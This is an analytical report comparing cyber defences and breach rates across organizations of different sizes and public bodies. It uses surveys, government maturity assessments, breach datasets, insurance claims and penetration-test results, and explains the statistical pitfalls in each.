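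Marsh McLennan describes no adjustment for company size, so some of the 4.8 ratio could reflect large companies having both lower ratings and more incidents. The five groups had only about 375 incidents between them, which makes the ratios imprecise. The sample covers only companies that obtained insurance. Insurers already use Bitsight's data to choose customers and may have rejected some of the worst-rated applicants, in which case the true difference could be larger. Bitsight has a commercial interest in the result, though it had no access to the claims data.

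An older study, *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019), dealt with size more directly, using Bitsight's 2015 data on nearly 37,000 organizations. The researchers calculated the fraction of each organization's internet-facing services that had each kind of weakness, rather than recording whether the organization had at least one weakness. This fraction is much closer to *p* than to P. As the outcome, they measured infections by botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. They counted one "infection day" for each day an address was infected and divided the total by the number of employees.

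Infection rates were higher in organizations that had more encryption errors, more risky services open to the internet and more file sharing by employees. File sharing might spread malware directly, but encryption errors are unlikely to. Edwards and colleagues therefore suggest a common cause, security immaturity, rather than claiming that the weaknesses caused the infections. In their account, an organization that neglects its encryption also neglects infected laptops.

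If they are right, fixing only the visible weakness would improve an organization's rating without making it much safer. An insurer could test this by warning a random half of its exposed clients about a particular KEV and comparing the two groups' later claims. If the warned clients fixed the flaw but had just as many incidents as the others, the KEV would be mainly a symptom of wider neglect.

Ratings based on scans also exclude many small firms because they have no internet addresses of their own. In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) avoided this problem by using a program to visit organizations' websites and record the technologies they used, such as publishing software, advertising trackers and protection against bots. They trained a model to distinguish organizations with reported incidents from popular websites with no known incident. Given one organization of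 each kind, the model rated the one with the incident as riskier 89% of the time.

That accuracy may partly reflect how Sarabi and colleagues built the sample. Organizations in breach reports may differ from randomly chosen websites in size, industry and country, and a website's technology is related to all three. A model can use those differences without learning much about security. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) adds that companies report breaches inconsistently, so some organizations that researchers count as unharmed have probably had incidents too.

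Even an accurate model produces mostly false alarms when incidents are rare. At one setting, the model identified between 76% and 88% of organizations with incidents, depending on the source of the reports, and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. If it performed equally well on 1,000 organizations with Marsh McLennan's incident rate of 2.35%, it would flag about 20 that had an incident and 195 that did not, so fewer than one in ten flagged organizations would have had an incident. An insurer that prices thousands of policies can still profit from such a score.

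## Which defences do small and public organizations have?

Most organizations are too small to issue bonds or receive a security rating, so the evidence about them comes mainly from surveys and audits. Most of the answers are self-reported.

### What British businesses report

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is one of the few surveys that reaches very small firms. Between August and December 2025, the polling company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and weighted their answers to match the national mix of sizes, sectors and regions. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* explains that surveys without the smallest firms represent the business population badly, because those firms are the overwhelming majority of it.

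DSIT classes businesses with 1 to 9 employees as micro, 10 to 49 as small, 50 to 249 as medium and 250 or more as large. Verizon's breach report sets the limit for small and medium-sized businesses at 1,000 employees, so it would include many that DSIT classes as large.

| Share of businesses with | All | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup of any kind | 88% | 95% | 90% |
| Two-factor authentication for at least some access | 47% | 79% | 90% |
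| A policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| A formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| Staff training on cyber security in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |

The figures for all businesses mostly reflect micro businesses. Among micro businesses, 43% require two-factor authentication, the usual form of multifactor authentication, and 21% have a formal incident response plan. DSIT's estimates imply that there are about 1.4 million businesses, of which roughly 750,000 did not report requiring two-factor authentication anywhere. Charities are further behind, with 38% requiring two-factor authentication and 20% having the 14-day policy.

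Backups are the one defence in the table that barely varies with business size. The gap between medium and large businesses could be due to chance, since only 155 large ones took part. But the figures include any backup, even one that an intruder with the administrator's password could delete.

Many more businesses report having basic controls than have them certified. Cyber Essentials is a government-endorsed certificate for basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and patching. Only 5% of businesses hold it, though the share is 12% among small businesses and 35% among large ones. Just 2% hold the stricter Cyber Essentials Plus, which requires an external technical assessment. Roughly twelve times as many businesses say they have controls in all five areas. Many of those without a certificate may still have the controls, since only 17%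 of businesses had heard of the scheme.

### How far can the answers be trusted?

The 34% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many businesses patch within two weeks, because the question about updates concerns a policy. Staff may not follow the policy. Even among organizations that scan their own networks, Verizon found about a third of KEV instances still open after four weeks. But a five-person architecture firm with no policy may still patch quickly because its laptops install updates overnight.

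Ipsos asks to speak to whoever is most responsible for cyber security. In micro businesses, that person is often the owner or chief executive, and only 3% of these respondents have an IT job. Across businesses of all sizes, 22% of respondents did not know whether their business had insurance against cyber attacks, and 18% did not know whether it met any of three common security standards.

Year-to-year changes also need careful interpretation. The share of small businesses with a continuity plan covering cyber security fell from 53% to 44% in a year, returning to about its level two years earlier. The drop is statistically significant, but firms rarely abolish a written plan, so much of the rise and fall probably depends on which firms Ipsos surveyed. The rise in two-factor authentication among micro businesses, from 35% to 43%, is more plausible because one software supplier can turn it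 on for thousands of customers at once.

Larger businesses are more likely to report breaches. Over the previous 12 months, 42% of micro, 46% of small, 65% of medium and 69% of large businesses identified a breach or attack. Most incidents were minor. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing (deceptive messages), and the median cost of the most disruptive incident was zero. DSIT also counts cyber crime, a narrower category, which affected 17% of micro businesses and 48% of large ones. Only 3% of all businesses experienced a cyber crime other than phishing.

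All of these figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, which could include much of what happens to small firms and the quiet intrusions that matter most. Only 48% of all businesses have some form of monitoring, compared with 91% of large ones. Businesses without monitoring can still notice some attacks, such as phishing emails. But in the extreme case where they notice none, and attackers strike monitored and unmonitored businesses equally often, the reported rates of 43% for all businesses and 69% for large ones would imply true rates of 90% (43/48) and 76% (69/91). Large businesses would then have a lower rate than businesses overall.

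### How a maturity scale assigns levels

Governments often score their own agencies on a maturity scale instead of asking yes-or-no questions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is responsible for the country's cyber security, recommends eight groups of defences called the Essential Eight. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) gives results for 180 federal bodies, 94% of the total.

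Each body has a level from 0 to 3 on each of the eight strategies. It reaches a level only if it has every control that ASD specifies for that level, or an equally protective substitute for any it lacks. The body's overall level is its lowest level on any strategy. ASD designs the higher levels to withstand more skilled attackers. Core government agencies have had to reach Level 2 since July 2022.

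The middle column below shows an invented agency, and the right-hand column shows the real results.

| Strategy | Invented agency's level | Federal bodies at Level 2 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict macros (small programs inside Office documents) | 3 | 81% |
| Back up regularly | 2 | 67% |
| Patch operating systems | 3 | 62% |
| Patch applications | 2 | 56% |
| Switch off risky features in applications | 2 | 49% |
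| Let only approved programs run | 2 | 48% |
| Restrict administrator privileges | 2 | 46% |
| Multifactor authentication | 1 | 34% |
| Overall | 1 | 22% |

The invented agency's average is 2.1, but its overall level is 1 because its multifactor authentication is at Level 1. Using the lowest level as the overall score reflects how an attacker looks for the weakest point, but it also gives an agency with one gap the same score as an agency at Level 1 on everything.

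The results suggest that strong defences occur together. If the eight strategies were independent, multiplying their percentages shows that only 0.7% of bodies would reach Level 2 on all of them. The actual share was 22%, and it could not have exceeded 34%, the share that reached Level 2 for multifactor authentication. About two-thirds of the bodies that reached Level 2 for multifactor authentication therefore reached it on every other strategy too. An intruder who gets past a weak login is also more likely than average to find weak defences behind it. Some of the clustering may come from how officials answered, since one who rates a single strategy generously probably rates the rest generously too.

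Scores also depend on the definitions used that year. In November 2023, ASD began to require multifactor authentication that resists phishing and stopped accepting weak second factors such as security questions. TechRepublic's *Australian Government Agencies Failing to Keep Up With Cyber Security Change* reports that the share of agencies at Level 2 for multifactor authentication dropped from 54% to 23%, although their logins had not become easier to break. The same change largely explains why the overall share at Level 2 was 25% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. DSIT counts any two-factor authentication, so its figure of 90% for large British businesses is not evidence that they are ahead of Australian agencies.

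ASD checks a few practices itself by scanning agencies from outside. In May 2025, 85% of the agencies' email domains had effective protection against forged senders, but only 52% of agencies had protected at least 90% of their domains. The share of web servers with effective encryption fell from 35% to 32% in a year, mostly because ASD found badly configured servers that its earlier scans had missed.

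### What do independent assessors find?

Australia's 22% figure is based almost entirely on self-assessment, since ASD's experts carried out only seven full assessments that year. The UK has a scheme called GovAssure for independent assessments of departments' IT systems. By August 2024, assessors had examined 58 critical systems and found significant gaps, according to *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. The office's full report, *Government cyber resilience* (2025), lists asset management, monitoring and response planning among the controls at low maturity.

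Australian agencies rated themselves highly on similar topics. ASD reports that 92% had identified their most essential systems and data, and 90% had an incident response plan. These figures are only roughly comparable with GovAssure's, because the countries and questions differ and GovAssure examines critical systems rather than a random sample. Self-assessments would still be expected to give higher scores, because an agency can answer yes in a survey if it merely has a plan, while an assessor can read the plan and ask when staff last rehearsed it. Measuring this bias properly would require a self-assessment and an independent assessment of the same systems on the same scale.

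Old technology is a problem in both countries. In Australia, 59% of federal bodies said it had hindered their work on the Essential Eight. Bodies kept it mainly because they lacked dedicated funding and a workable replacement. British departments were using at least 228 outdated systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* reports that 28% of these systems (about 64) were rated red for the likelihood and impact of risks.

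Poireault (2026), in *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*, reports that the British government is moving away from mandatory controls after a critical audit of its 2022 cyber strategy. If departments no longer have to meet a common set of controls, comparing them could become harder.

### American state and local governments

The largest body of evidence on local government is the annual US review described in the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR)*. Participants anonymously score themselves from 1 to 7 on a range of security activities, with a recommended minimum of 5. The Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025) reports 4,151 participants in the 2024 edition, including 3,538 local bodies.

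In the 2023 edition, 46% of state governments but only 35% of local ones met the benchmark, according to StateScoop's *Local governments need more cyber funding, report finds*. Another 30% of local governments had no security activities or only informal ones. The gap already existed in 2019, when states scored an average of 4.78 and local governments 3.61, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2019 NCSR Summary Report* (2021).

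Local governments are probably worse defended than those scores suggest. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments, counting school and special-purpose districts, and only about 4% of that number took part in 2024. Participation is voluntary, and a town with nobody in charge of security is unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire about it. The Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (2024) reports that maturity rose 4% in a year among returning participants, but governments that take part every year are likely to be the ones most committed to improving their security.

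A high score is also easier to get on the review's scale than on Australia's. The review averages scores, so strong monitoring can make up for poor recovery planning, and the hypothetical agency with one weak strategy would still score well. A participant can also meet the recommended minimum for an activity by formally accepting the risk of not doing it.

### When a company knowingly leaves a flaw open

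In the Chainguard survey, 66% of security leaders at billion-dollar companies, but far fewer at smaller ones, admitted knowingly leaving serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes. These results are harder to interpret because they can include flaws whose risk was formally accepted. A manager who records a flaw, confirms that a firewall blocks access to it and postpones the patch until the next planned outage could earn a passing score in the American review, but the same decision would count toward Chainguard's 66%.

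Security vendors disagree about what the result means. The IT Nerd (2026), in *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*, collected three responses:

- John Strand of Black Hills Information Security sees evidence against the common belief that large organizations are more secure, and points to the old technology they have accumulated over decades.
- Darin Fredde of Ridge Security replies that an unpatched flaw does not automatically give an attacker a usable path, and that companies should test which ones do.
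- Sharon Hagi of Finite State thinks the problem is worse than the survey suggests, because most companies do not know all the flaws in their products.

Fredde's and Hagi's companies both sell products that fit their readings, and Chainguard sells software security too. The readings are compatible, since a large company can have many old systems, good protection around some of them and no record of others. To find out which of these matters most, researchers would have to follow a sample of the open flaws and check how many an attacker could use.

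The survey covers no small firms, because every company in it would be large by DSIT's definition. Money was not the main constraint for most of these companies. Poireault reports that 70% of respondents found it easy to get a budget for defence against AI-driven threats, yet 39% had bought tools they had not started using.

### The security poverty line

Small organizations may lack the resources to defend themselves adequately. Around 2011 Wendy Nather, then an analyst at 451 Research, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level of resources below which an organization cannot do so. She counts expertise and influence over suppliers as resources, as well as money. If she is right, advice and warnings will do little for organizations below the line, which cannot act on them.

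Fixed costs are a reason to expect such a line. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 full-time employees before holidays and sick leave. That is 0.04% of the workforce at a company of 10,000 and 42% at a company of ten. In the 2023 American review, 80% of participants had fewer than five dedicated security employees, so most could barely have staffed that one post.

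The British figures fit this account fairly well. Small firms mostly have the defences that come with a product. Among all businesses, 81% have up-to-date malware protection, compared with 93% of large ones. The gap is far wider for defences that take up employees' time, such as training (19% and 84%) and incident response plans (25% and 76%). One medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that its new customer-management software did not support multifactor authentication. The company had adopted the software even though the respondent had already raised the problem. A bank with thousands of users might have persuaded the supplier to add the feature.

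But a shortage of resources is only part of the explanation. Many online services include two-factor authentication at no extra charge, yet fewer than half of micro businesses require it. Security is a low priority for senior management in 30% of micro businesses, compared with 0% of large ones. Giving security a low priority may be sensible for a firm with little worth stealing. Large organizations can also lack security staff. In several British government departments, more than half of cyber security posts were vacant in 2023–24.

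### What does outsourcing change?

A cloud or security provider can spread the cost of one expert team over thousands of customers. An email service that patches its own servers does a job that a small firm would probably do late or not at all. Small and medium businesses outsource security most often, at 64% and 70%, compared with 44% of micro and 42% of large businesses. Large firms presumably rely more on their own staff, and some micro firms may not be able to afford a provider.

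The customer usually still decides who has an account, what each person may do and how they log in. Those settings are a common weak point, and Verizon's cloud data show that companies can take months to correct them.

Small firms that use an outside security provider also depend on that provider's own defences, which few of them examine. Only 22% of small businesses formally review the security risks from their immediate suppliers. Since 64% have an outside security provider, at least 42% have one but do no such review. Among micro businesses, the figure is at least 32%.

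Sharing a provider can lower the average risk while making the worst case much worse. Suppose 1,000 firms defend themselves, and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. About 50 will have one each year, and rarely more than 70. Now suppose they all move to a provider with a 1% annual chance of a breach that exposes every customer. The expected number of victims falls from 50 a year to 10, but in an average of one year in a hundred, all 1,000 firms are exposed at once.

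*Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes two incidents of this kind. In 2023 attackers used a single flaw in MOVEit, a popular file-transfer program, to expose data from more than 2,700 organizations, including state health, education and motor-vehicle departments. In 2025 a breach at PowerSchool, which stores student records for schools, exposed data on about 60 million students and 10 million teachers. A school district could have followed every recommendation for its own network and still had its students' records exposed.

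Outsourcing can also make a break-in more expensive while lowering the attacker's cost per victim. If each of the 1,000 firms costs $1,000 to break into and the provider costs $200,000, breaking into the provider is 200 times as expensive, but an attacker who succeeds pays only $200 per victim. The effect of automation depends on how the attacker gets in. The MOVEit attackers used a zero-day, which modest help from automation would not provide. Automation does make known methods cheaper, such as trying stolen passwords on the accounts of a provider's administrators.

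## Are small organizations breached more often than large ones?

Small organizations account for most recorded breaches, largely because most organizations are small. Large organizations have more recorded breaches per organization in every major dataset, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to more than a thousandfold, depending on who keeps the records and which organizations they count.

### How researchers assemble a breach dataset

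Nobody records every breach, so researchers combine partial records. Verizon collects cases from police, forensic firms, law firms, insurers, industry groups and its own investigators. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorized party definitely obtained data, which excludes attacks that only took a website offline.

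Each contributor sees a different selection of victims. Forensic firms see those who can pay for an investigation, police see those who report the crime, and insurers see those who bought a policy. Ransomware gangs run leak sites, where they publish data from victims who refuse to pay. Counts from these sites miss most of the victims who paid (about 31% of victims in Verizon's data) and may include companies that a gang falsely claims to have breached.

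In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, the case meets Verizon's quality rules, and a contributor has access to it. A small firm that wipes an infected server and carries on will probably leave no record. Ransomware was present in 48% of the recorded breaches, but Martin-Vegue warns that this does not mean an organization has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack.

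Verizon calls its data a "sample of convenience". Its margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points for the full sample, covers only chance variation. Doubling the number of cases would shrink that margin but would not add the kinds of breach that contributors never see.

The small-business data show signs of this selection. Outsiders seeking money caused practically all recorded breaches at small businesses, and mistakes caused almost none. At public bodies, mistakes caused 31% of recorded breaches, and most of those were letters or emails sent to the wrong person. Small businesses must make the same mistake, but Verizon's contributors evidently don't hear about it.

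### What Verizon found at small businesses

Verizon's 2026 data include 7,152 confirmed breaches at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. In 26% of these breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, in 13% by using stolen credentials, and in 9% by phishing. Across organizations of all sizes, the figures were 31% for vulnerabilities and 13% for stolen credentials.

Small businesses could have a smaller share of breaches from exploited flaws without patching better, because the share doesn't measure how often firms are breached. If 20 in every 1,000 small firms had a breach each year, compared with 10 in every 1,000 firms overall, exploited flaws would cause 5.2 breaches per 1,000 small firms and 3.1 per 1,000 firms overall.

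The same problem affects Verizon's figure that about 96% of ransomware victims of known size had fewer than 1,000 employees. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) similarly found that 98% of 10,402 insurance claims came from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue. Neither figure can show whether small or large firms are at greater risk without a count of the firms of each size that could have been victims.

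### Adding the missing denominator

Let *v* be the share of victims that are large and *f* the share of all firms that are large. A large firm's chance of being a victim, relative to a small firm's, is:

relative rate = [v / (1 − v)] ÷ [f / (1 − f)]

If 4% of victims and 0.2% of all firms are large, the ratio of large to small firms is 0.0417 among victims and 0.0020 overall. Dividing the first by the second gives about 21, so a large firm is about 21 times as likely as a small one to appear among the victims, even though 96% of victims are small.

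Official US counts can replace the assumed 0.2%. Apollo's *2.3 million firms in the US with more than 5 employees* (2024) uses Census Bureau data to show that 19,688 firms had 500 or more employees in 2021. Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story* gives 5.58 million firms with 1 to 499 employees in 2023. By these counts, about 0.35% of firms with employees have 500 or more. Fewer have 1,000 or more, so the relative rate must be at least 12.

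In the 2000s, slightly under half of US firms with 500 or more employees had at least 1,000. If that still holds, *f* is about 0.17% and the relative rate is about 25. Rounding alone makes this imprecise. The 96% share of small victims could be anything from 95.5% to 96.5% before rounding, which gives relative rates from 28 down to 22. The victims in Verizon's data also come from many countries, and the rate would be higher where large firms are rarer than in the United States.

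The result reverses when victims are counted per employee instead of per firm. *Major Industries by NAICs Codes*, a table of US firms in 2006, shows that firms with 500 or more employees had 59.7 million of the 119.9 million private-sector workers. Firms with 1,000 or more had a little over 40% of the total. If that 40% share is still about right, small firms have roughly 18 times as many recorded ransomware victims per employee as large firms.

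Unequal reporting could explain some or all of the 25-fold gap. If an attack on a large firm is five times as likely as one on a small firm to reach Verizon with the victim's size recorded, the true ratio is 5. The gap would disappear if attacks on large firms were 25 times as likely to be in the data, for example if contributors recorded half of them and only 2% of attacks on small firms. That difference is extreme but possible, because a small firm may have no investigator or insurer and may never call the police.

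### The denominator can change the gap from 1,170 to 6

The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, compares the number of incidents with the number of firms in each of six revenue bands. The incidents come from a database of more than 150,000, compiled from public sources such as breach disclosures, company filings and lawsuits. The firm counts come from Dun & Bradstreet, a business-data company.

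| Annual revenue | Incidents relative to number of firms | Chance of at least one incident in a year, relative to the overall median |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 77 | 2.49 |
| More than $100 billion | 620 | 3.46 |

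The middle column appears to be each band's share of incidents divided by its share of firms. The study's wording sometimes suggests incidents per firm, but it cannot be that, because 20 giant companies with 620 incidents each would account for all of the roughly 12,000 incidents the institute counts each year. The largest companies have about 1,170 times the incident rate of the smallest in the middle column, but are only 5.8 times as likely to have an incident in the right-hand column.

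The main reason is that the right-hand column covers only organizations already in the incident database. The Cyentia Institute argues that nobody knows how many organizations exist worldwide, and that those prone to future incidents have probably had one before. But this restriction leaves out nearly all small firms and very few of the largest.

Suppose there are 100,000 small firms, of which 1,000 are in the database because they have had a publicly recorded incident at some point. If 60 of those have an incident this year, the rate is 6% of the small firms in the database but 0.06% of all small firms. Suppose also that there are 100 giants, all in the database, and that 35 have an incident this year. Their rate of 35% is 5.8 times the small firms' rate if we count only firms in the database, and 583 times if we count all firms. The two columns also differ because a giant with ten incidents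 in a year adds ten to the middle column but only one to the right-hand column.

The same restriction applies to the institute's estimate that a typical firm has a 9.3% chance of an incident in the next year. That figure would greatly overstate the risk of a recorded incident at a randomly chosen small firm. An earlier edition of the study, which Claims Journal (2020) summarized, put the yearly chance of a breach at about 50% for the 250 largest US firms and 2% for small and mid-sized ones.

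The gap seems to be narrowing. Over the past 15 years, the modelled chance of an incident more than doubled for firms with revenue below $100 million and fell by about a third for the largest (50% according to the study's summary). Attackers may be turning to smaller firms, but part of the change could come from better records. The institute notes a growing number of small losses from accidental disclosures and suggests that new reporting rules may be responsible.

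### What insurers' claims add

Insurers can calculate claim rates because they know how many customers they have, including those who never had an incident. Coalition (2026), which insures more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, publishes claim rates by revenue. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives the detailed figures. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) has similar data for three regions.

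| Insurer and region | Claims per 100 policies in 2025, smallest firms | Largest firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, five countries | 1.21 | 5.72 | 4.7 |
| Chubb, United States | 1.39 | 9.95 | 7.2 |
| Chubb, Europe and UK | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.1 |
| Chubb, Australia and New Zealand | 0.29 | 14.22 | 49 |

Coalition and Chubb use different revenue bands. Coalition compares firms below $25 million with those above $100 million. Chubb's US figures compare firms below $100 million with those of $1 billion or more. Outside the United States, Chubb's report uses limits of $10 million and $500 million, but Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives the US bands for the same European data.

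Chubb says that large firms in Europe file insurance claims less often than those in the United States, mainly because third parties rarely sue them. Some American claims involve no break-in. In one case, thousands of people accused a subscription website of breaking a California privacy law by using a tracking pixel, which is code that reports visitors' activity to another company. Their claims settled for about $6.5 million.

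Lawsuits do not explain the Australian figures. Chubb describes the legal environment there as relatively benign, yet its large customers there made claims more often than its large American customers in 2025. Chubb may insure few large companies in the region, which would make their claim rate volatile, but the rate was above 7 per 100 policies every year from 2020 to 2025. Even within one insurer, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 49 by region, so no single ratio is safe to apply to organizations in general.

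In the European data, the claim rate for small firms in 2025 was 1.58, the same as in 2020. Chubb takes the 86% rise in their claims between 2024 and 2025 as a sign that criminals are targeting them more, but such a short trend can easily mislead.

Claims are an imperfect count of break-ins for two other reasons. Fraud through compromised email accounts or diverted payments made up 58% of Coalition's claims, and ransomware only 21%. Large companies also tend to have higher deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays, so they have less reason to report minor incidents.

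Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking firms directly. In the UK survey, large businesses were only 1.6 times as likely as micro businesses to report a breach or attack, though most of those incidents were minor. Moody's also recorded incidents among the organizations it rates, but published the results by sector and region, not by size.

### Small firms lose less money but more of their revenue

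Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyzed 69,683 US cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Here Verizon defines small businesses by revenue instead of number of employees.

| Annual revenue | Median loss | Loss as a share of revenue, worst 2.5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Below $25 million | $38,000 | Over 7% |
| $25 million to $250 million | $96,000 | Up to 2% |
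| Above $250 million | $283,000 | Up to 2% |

A typical incident cost a large company more than seven times what it cost a small one, and the most expensive 2.5% of large companies' claims exceeded $22 million. But a loss of 7% of revenue could wipe out a small firm's profit for the year.

The medians probably exaggerate how much more a typical incident costs a large company. Verizon excluded claims on which the insurer paid nothing and set nothing aside, because the loss could have been any amount up to the deductible. A $50,000 loss might therefore count at a small firm with a $5,000 deductible but not at a large one with a $250,000 deductible. The figures also omit uninsured costs and damage to reputation, which understates losses at firms of every size.

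Coalition's average loss was $77,000 for its smallest customers and $268,000 for its largest. Multiplying these losses by the claim rates gives an expected annual cost of about $930 for a small customer and $15,300 for a large one. That is 0.019% of revenue for a firm with $5 million in revenue and 0.008% for a firm with $200 million. The small firm can expect to lose more than twice as large a share of its revenue, even though it files claims about a fifth as often.

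The source of the data affects estimated losses even more than it affects estimated frequency. For 2024, the median loss was about $110,000 in Verizon's insurance claims, $950,000 in the public records that the Cyentia Institute used, and $28.5 million among incidents found by Feedly, a company that tracks threats partly through news coverage. Reporters have little reason to cover a $40,000 loss at a local accountant, so someone who learns about breaches from the news will conclude that victims are usually large and losses enormous.

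### Why do large organizations appear more often?

Coalition attributes the difference to large organizations' "massive attack surface", meaning the many places where an attacker could try to get in. A firm with about 4.8 times as many equally risky ways in would have a claim rate of 5.72% instead of 1.21%, according to the formula for "at least one" weakness. Companies with over $100 million in revenue probably have far more than five times as many machines and employees as those below $25 million.

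Size alone could therefore explain the whole gap in both Coalition's data and the ransomware figures. Firms with 1,000 or more employees have on average about 450 times as many employees as smaller firms, but appear among the ransomware victims only about 25 times as often. Better defences could be one reason the 25-fold difference isn't larger. Another is that an attack counts as one incident whether it affects ten employees or ten thousand, so incidents per employee would tend to fall with size even if every firm took equal care.

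Attackers can also demand more money from large firms. In an earlier analysis by Verizon, the median initial ransom demand was about 1.3% of the victim's revenue. That would be $13 million for a company with $1 billion in revenue and $130,000 for one with $10 million, so an attacker has reason to put much more effort into the larger company. This matters less for ransomware gangs that pick their victims opportunistically, as Verizon reports many do.

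Better detection probably explains more of the gap for quiet data theft than for ransomware, because even a firm without monitoring will notice a ransom note and files that no longer open. Differences in monitoring therefore affect ransomware comparisons less, though a small firm may still tell nobody about the attack.

Disclosure rules have the greatest effect on datasets built from public records. The Cyentia Institute attributes the high incident rate among public bodies to stricter reporting requirements than those in the private sector. It also suspects that some records assign a subsidiary's incident to its parent company, so a small victim is counted as a large one. Insurance claims depend less on such rules, because a customer of any size has to report a loss to get paid. This may be one reason most insurers' ratios are so much smaller than 1,170.

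Weaker defences would make small firms easier to breach, so they cannot explain why large firms appear more often. Preparedness also may not rise steadily with size. The US Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) found a U-shaped pattern, most clearly in finance, with mid-sized firms scoring lower than small and large ones. It suggests that mid-sized firms' preparedness may lag behind their exposure. If lower preparedness were the main influence on claims, mid-sized firms should claim most often, but Chubb's mid-sized US customers made 5.22 claims per 100 policies, between the rates for small and large ones.

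### What breach rates reveal about hardness

A recorded breach rate depends on how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how often someone records the breach. How well an organization is defended mainly affects how often attackers succeed, and differences in attempts or recording can easily hide that effect.

Suppose a small firm faces one serious attempt a year, with a 5% chance of success, and researchers learn of 20% of successful attacks on such firms. Its recorded breach rate is 1% a year. A large firm faces 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and researchers learn of 90% of the successes. Its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, which gives a recorded rate of 8.6%. The large firm appears almost nine times as easy to breach, even though each attempt against it is 50 times less likely to succeed.

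A breach shows that at least one attacker could get in with the skill and money they were willing to use, but the absence of a breach is much weaker evidence that an organization is well defended. Coalition's smallest customers filed 1.21 claims per 100 policies in 2025, but that doesn't mean nearly 99% of them could have withstood a determined attacker.

Insurers could estimate hardness better by comparing firms that faced the same attack. Among Coalition's ransomware cases where investigators identified the targeted technology, 59% involved a virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees connect to the company network from elsewhere. If criminals began attacking a certain model of VPN device wherever they found it, an insurer could identify all its customers with that model and compare the share of small and large firms that were broken into, and the share of those break-ins that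 ended in encrypted files. Provided the criminals tried every device, differences in the break-in rate would mostly reflect patching and login security, and differences in the encryption rate would reflect how well each group detected and contained intruders.

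## What happens when testers or AI agents attack real networks?

Breach records and insurance claims rarely show how hard an intruder had to work. Deliberate tests come closer to measuring this because the organizers know the attacker's goal, skill and time limit.

### What a test can establish

Organizations mostly buy two kinds of test. In a penetration test, specialists spend a week or two looking for as many exploitable weaknesses as they can in systems the client has approved, usually with the IT department's knowledge. In a red-team exercise, they pursue one goal, such as reaching the payroll database, and try to avoid notice. Most of the client's staff don't know about the exercise. Both tests show whether an intruder could get in, and a red-team exercise also shows whether anyone would detect and stop them.

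As with breaches, a successful attack is better evidence of how well a network is defended than a failed one. If the testers don't reach the payroll database, the client learns only that those testers found no way in during a two-week test, using the methods the client allowed.

The client's choices also bias the results. Organizations that arrange tests have someone who cares about security, so they are probably better defended than average. Some clients exclude an old, fragile system that a real attacker would choose first, which makes their defenses look stronger than they are. Giving the testers an ordinary employee's account to save time, as other clients do, has the opposite effect.

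### Government testers usually logged in

CISA (2024) published combined results from 143 "risk and vulnerability assessments" that it and the US Coast Guard carried out in fiscal year 2023. The assessments covered federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators, and some state, local and tribal governments. The testers looked for the easiest way in that would not disrupt the organization's work.

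| How testers gained initial access | Share of successes | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Valid accounts (default, stolen or forgotten logins) | 41.3% | 135 |
| Links in targeted phishing emails | 26.3% | 86 |
| Everything else | 32.4% | 106 |

CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) labels these percentages "success rates", but they add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all successes. A technique that worked nine times out of ten would still have a small share if testers rarely tried it. Every published percentage for initial access matches a whole number of successes out of 327, and the last column lists those numbers.

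If CISA counted each technique at most once per assessment, testers used valid accounts successfully in 135 of 143 assessments, or 94%. The true share is lower if some organizations account for several of the 135. CISA also includes accounts that testers obtained from inside the network, so 94% would not be the share of organizations that an outsider broke into.

The shares are also unreliable for tracking trends. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attacks that used valid accounts made up 54% of the successful ones in the previous year's assessments. The drop to 41% could mean that organizations improved their passwords, or that testers had more success with other techniques.

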